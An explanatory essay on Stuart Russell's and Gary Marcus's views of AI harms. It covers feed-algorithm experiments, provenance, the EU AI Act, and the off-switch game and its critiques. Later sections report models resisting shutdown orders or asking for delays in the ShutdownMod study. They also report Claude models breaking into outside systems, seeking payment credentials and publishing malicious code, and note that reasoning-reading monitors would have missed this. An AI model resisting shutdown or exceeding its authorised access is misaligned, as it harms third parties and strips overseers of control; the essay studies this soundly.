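Russell complained in 2023 that platforms' secrecy prevented large experiments on their recommendation algorithms. Researchers have since run some without a platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each user's feed to an LLM, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

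Compared with users whose feeds stayed the same, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers said each change was about as large as three years of the long-term growth in hostility between the parties. These changes are striking for one week, but the margins of error were wide and nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

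The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It gives less support to Russell's claim that platforms profit from making people hostile. Neither change had a significant effect on how long people used X or how often they shared posts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If larger studies confirm this, platforms could reduce hostility without losing much engagement.

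Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had little effect, which the paper offers as an explanation for the earlier results.

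The algorithmic feed showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia. Users started following some of the activists and, according to the University of St.Gallen, kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off can therefore miss effects it has already had.

The effects were modest. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports a 4.7-percentage-point increase in the share of users who prioritised issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration. Users did not change which party they identified with. The researchers showed that a feed can raise engagement and change opinions at the same time, and that the change in opinions can last after exposure to the feed ends. They did not show that X's algorithm changed people's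 opinions because doing so would bring in more clicks later, which is the central step in Russell's argument.

### Whether the apocalypse arrived

The episode's list of topics includes a "misinformation apocalypse." If that means AI-generated falsehoods making it impossible to hold an election or agree on basic facts, it had not happened by December 2026. Marcus's broader prediction, that people would lose trust in everything, is harder to test. Trust in the media and government was already low in the United States before ChatGPT, and it is hard to use surveys to separate the effect of LLMs from that of other events since then.

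Kapoor and Narayanan think Marcus focused on the supply of misinformation when he should have focused on the demand. They argue that people who want stories that flatter their own side have always been able to find them, so a larger supply changes little. This explains 2024 well, but it explains the persuasion experiments less well, since the models there shifted the views of people who had not gone looking for a new opinion, and had the most effect on those who disagreed at the start.

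In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (24 October 2026), Marcus listed "wholesale disinformation" among many harms. Others included non-consensual pornographic deepfakes, phishing scams, surveillance, the unpaid use of artists' and writers' work, governments' subtle influence on LLMs, and a wave of hacking that month. He also mentioned "cognitive surrender", which roughly means letting machines think for us. He granted that job losses had been smaller than some expected and that some of his friends had benefited from AI, mainly in coding. Even so, he thought it was "not hard" to argue that generative AI had done society more harm than good.

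Marcus listed these harms without estimating the size of each, and a fair total would have to include the benefits to everyone who uses the technology, not only his friends. His list does suggest that easily made fakes do the most harm in scams and pornographic deepfakes. A scammer needs to fool only one person once, and a pornographic deepfake can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Swinging an election is harder because it requires persuading many people, most of whom already have firm opinions and hear from both sides.

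### Digital provenance

Marcus and Russell both wanted better ways of showing where information came from. With digital provenance, a camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the image file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash, along with details such as the time. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone later alters even one pixel, the image no longer matches the signed hash. Editing software that supports the system adds its own signed entry, so a reader can see, for instance, that a newspaper cropped the photograph.

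The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not carry it over and many platforms remove such data when users upload a file. As long as most genuine photographs have no record, a missing record doesn't prove that a photograph is fake. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the scene was staged or the camera was pointing at a screen. For text, which was Marcus's main example, a signature can at best confirm who published an article, not whether the article is true.

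Developers can mark AI output by hiding a pattern in it that software can detect. This works best when companies cooperate, since someone who runs a downloaded model can often switch the marking off. Rewriting a text can also erase its pattern. Russell told the Senate that the country needed enforceable standards in this area. He also wanted independent bodies to rate sources of information, much as auditors check company accounts, and preferred that to letting platforms decide what to remove.

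### The right to know that it is a machine

Russell also called for an "absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. The need for this right became clear in January 2024, when a political consultant had thousands of New Hampshire voters called with an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary.

According to Summify's summary, the Harris episode says the European Union had already banned such impersonation in its AI Act. But Russell still described the Act as a draft in July 2023, and it did not become law until 2024. It also does not ban impersonation outright. Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, with looser rules for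 art and satire.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed giving developers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The proposal did not change the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Regulators can enforce Article 50 against companies that do business in Europe, but it will not make a foreign intelligence service label its chatbots.

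### Approval before release

Russell's most ambitious remedy was an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. He argued that developers should have to show that a system meets safety criteria before they release it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. In his view, the public should not have to bear the consequences if developers cannot show this. He often pointed out that sandwiches were subject to far more rules than AI.

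A drug regulator knows roughly what to look for, such as deaths, side effects and recovery rates, but someone testing a recommender would first have to decide which changes in a person's opinions are harmful. Carroll and colleagues suggested a way around this. A developer would predict how a new recommender would change its users' tastes and compare the result with how those tastes would develop if users saw a random selection of content. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of harm. In their simulation, a recommender penalized for such differences left its users much closer to their original tastes. Its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, which suggests why a company that depends on advertising might not adopt the method voluntarily.

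Platforms could also test a new feed on a few thousand volunteers for several weeks before giving it to everyone, as drug companies do with medicines. Gauthier and colleagues have shown that seven weeks is long enough to detect some political effects. They also found that turning the algorithm off afterwards did not undo its effects, which is a good reason to test first.

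## The control problem, and where Russell and Marcus part

A company can switch off a recommendation algorithm that it discovers is harmful. Russell's deeper worry is that people could become unable to switch off a more capable machine, even if nobody designed it to resist them.

### The coffee robot

Russell's standard example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose it calculates a 95% chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves its off switch alone, and a 99% chance if it disables the switch first, because then nobody can turn it off on the way. Since its objective counts only coffee, disabling the switch is the better choice. For the same reason, the robot will acquire money, information or access to other machines whenever they improve its chances. Nobody specified these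 emergent goals, and almost any objective can produce them.

A designer could add a reward for accepting shutdown, but the amount is hard to set. If the reward is too small, the robot still disables its off switch, and if it is too large, the robot switches itself off to collect the reward.

### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is a machine that tries to give people what they want but is uncertain what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but does not know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

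Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges correctly will approve the action when *U* is positive and press the switch when it is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* is, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so on average deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

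Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. Deferring is worth 7, because the person allows the action when *U* is +10 and blocks it when *U* is −15. The robot's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch working.

The argument works only if the person's choice carries information about *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from the press and would treat it like a power cut.

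### Human error

If the person in the example makes mistakes at rate *e*, she approves good actions with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*. Deferring to her is then worth 7(1 − *e*) − 4.5*e*, or 7 − 11.5*e*. When *e* exceeds about 39%, this is less than the 2.5 the robot can expect from acting without asking.

Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. But the threshold can be far lower than 39%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts Russell's example of a software assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5, so the assistant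 will book without asking if the user errs more than about 1.2% of the time. Misheard answers, white lies and self-deception could easily add up to that.

Neth also distinguished learning from deferring. The assistant always benefits from hearing the user's answer if it may then do as it likes, but it could hear "no" and book the hotel anyway.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that excess uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

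### A machine that has learned enough

A machine that keeps learning about people becomes more confident, which weakens its reason to defer to them. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −15, and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot acts |
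|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection against Russell's centre at Berkeley under the name "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and will learn it from people. But it is certain about making paperclips, so if people try to stop it, it treats that as, at most, evidence about the colour.

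Defenders of the approach reply that a machine stops deferring only once it knows what people want, and by then its obedience matters less. This reply works if the preferences the machine initially considered possible included the true ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programmer's error in describing the possible preferences can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. An off switch is most valuable when designers have made such an error, so the objection refutes any claim that uncertainty alone guarantees control. It doesn't show that a machine with a fixed objective would be safer, since such a machine never has a reason to defer.

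### Different information

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. Russell and his co-authors examined this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

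| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, because the code might crash, and approve on version 2.0. This is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore runs code without asking half the time.

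That is harmless in the example, because the assistant has the right objective and the worst result of running old code is a failed deletion. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information, or the machine less, made the best machine defer less often. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. Russell worries most about very capable machines, though, and they may know far more than they could explain to anyone.

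### Building machines that assist

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a person knows what she wants, an assistant does not, and both succeed to the extent that she gets it. Most early experiments involved about ten possible preferences or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number of possible goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰ in a building task in the video game Minecraft.

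A good human partner chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, which has to interpret them as lessons. A machine can't plan all of this fast enough while it works. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact method for problems where a single step can resolve the machine's uncertainty.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, studied partners who interact over many rounds. They compared the partners' total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Their learning methods guarantee about 63% of that total, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

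The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed learning method, which few people will do. It also assumes that her preferences never depend on what the assistant did earlier. It therefore doesn't cover a recommender system that changes its users, which is Russell's favourite example of a harmful objective.

### Whether current models stop when told

AI companies do not train their leading models as players in assistance games, so those models' responses to stop requests are worth testing. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, then recorded what seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one standard set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in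 sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that anyone can download.

In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the order was genuine, and in about a quarter the model said the task came first. In another test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had not submitted its finished work. This looks like Russell's coffee robot on a small scale, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

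Without the signature check, failures became much more common. The failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23% on the second set of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most readily, but it was not the safest model. When the researchers hid fake stop orders in files the models were reading, it obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed only one. In the off-switch game, a signature lowers *e*, the chance that the signal is misleading, which gives a reason to expect better compliance with signed orders. Engineers can improve the signal without solving the whole problem of human values.

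### Reliability or the right objective

Marcus also thinks people lack control over their machines. In a 2023 round table with Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson posted on his blog, Marcus said extinction was not particularly likely, but he worried about mayhem because "we don't know how to enforce that they do what we want". His solution is to build machines that people can inspect and that have common sense and an explicit representation of the values they should respect. Programmers could then check how a machine represented "harm" before letting it act.

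According to a machine-made summary of the Harris episode, Russell replied that even highly competent, reliable AI poses a control problem. The coffee robot, for example, could resist being turned off only if it had plenty of common sense about people and switches.

But each remedy depends on the other. The off-switch game assumes that the robot understands what the person means when she presses the button. A machine that misreads her has a high *e* no matter how uncertain it is about her preferences, so Russell's remedy needs the competence that Marcus asks for. Marcus's remedy requires getting the explicit values right, and Russell doubts that anyone can write them all down. Inspection would still help, because people who can read a machine's plans may notice a bad objective before they need the switch.

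### The break-ins of 2026

Real failures allow a better test of the disagreement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described how its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each model was supposed to find text hidden on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

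In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior comes closest to Russell's account. The model looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service and published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the site where Python programmers get most of their add-on software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Nobody had told it to acquire money, a phone number or other people's passwords. Those goals emerged as means to its objective of finding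 the text.

Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the record, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but attacked about as often, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a simple mistake about its surroundings had caused the attack, correcting it should have made more difference.

Claude Opus 4.7 fits Marcus's account better. It identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company's name matched the fictional target's. It almost never questioned this assumption, which a person with common sense would have checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

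The failures were of both kinds, and in Mythos 5 they were hard to separate. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier record, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the objective distorted the model's reading of the evidence, though the copies also lacked the original statement that there was no internet access, which may explain part of the difference. If an objective can bias a machine's beliefs, it is a mistake for Marcus to treat reliability as a separate engineering problem or for Russell to assume that the machine will learn without bias from what people do.

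The incidents do not support every part of Russell's account. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it could not, and then broke into outside systems. The behaviour was also less frequent in two newer models. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

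Uncertainty about what the operators wanted might have stopped the attacks, but only if the models had someone to ask, and they worked for between 10 and 34 hours with no one there.

### AI overseers and locked values

Anthropic's tests are also relevant to using AI to control AI, another of the episode's topics. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's own explanations can repeat the model's errors.

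Locking down a long list of core values in a machine is risky because, as Russell often argues, the list will leave something out. A shorter list could cover only what keeps the machine correctable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a precise test of whether an off switch works: if the machine waits and the person answers "off", the machine must end up off. The paper proves that a small set of such values is enough to keep a machine correctable in an adapted version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. People could then correct mistakes in the rest of the objective later. But nobody yet knows how to train a large neural network so that such values reliably hold.

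### Slowing AI

Russell and Marcus agreed most on policy. Both signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Russell said that many people had misunderstood the letter as a ban on AI research. He wanted companies to stop developing and releasing more powerful models long enough for regulation to catch up. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed.

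Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked for safety reviews before wide release, an agency that could recall products afterwards, and funding for research on AI that could reason about its own conduct. Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. Besides the measures on impersonation and information, he called for a mandatory kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Three years later, Claude models broke into other computers.

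On 30 May, between the two hearings, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed it, as did Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Marcus did not, in keeping with his view that extinction was unlikely.

Russell has since become more insistent. In October 2025 he joined more than 850 people in calling for a ban on superintelligence. That December, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) on The Diary Of A CEO, he said that the head of a leading AI company had described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because governments would then regulate. Asked whether he would press a button to stop all AI progress, Russell answered "Not yet", because he still saw a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. The July 2026 paper on assistance games continues his work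 on how to guarantee it.

In October 2026, Marcus argued against generative AI mainly by pointing to harms that people were already suffering, such as scams and deepfakes. Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing its models as one reason to support a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI.
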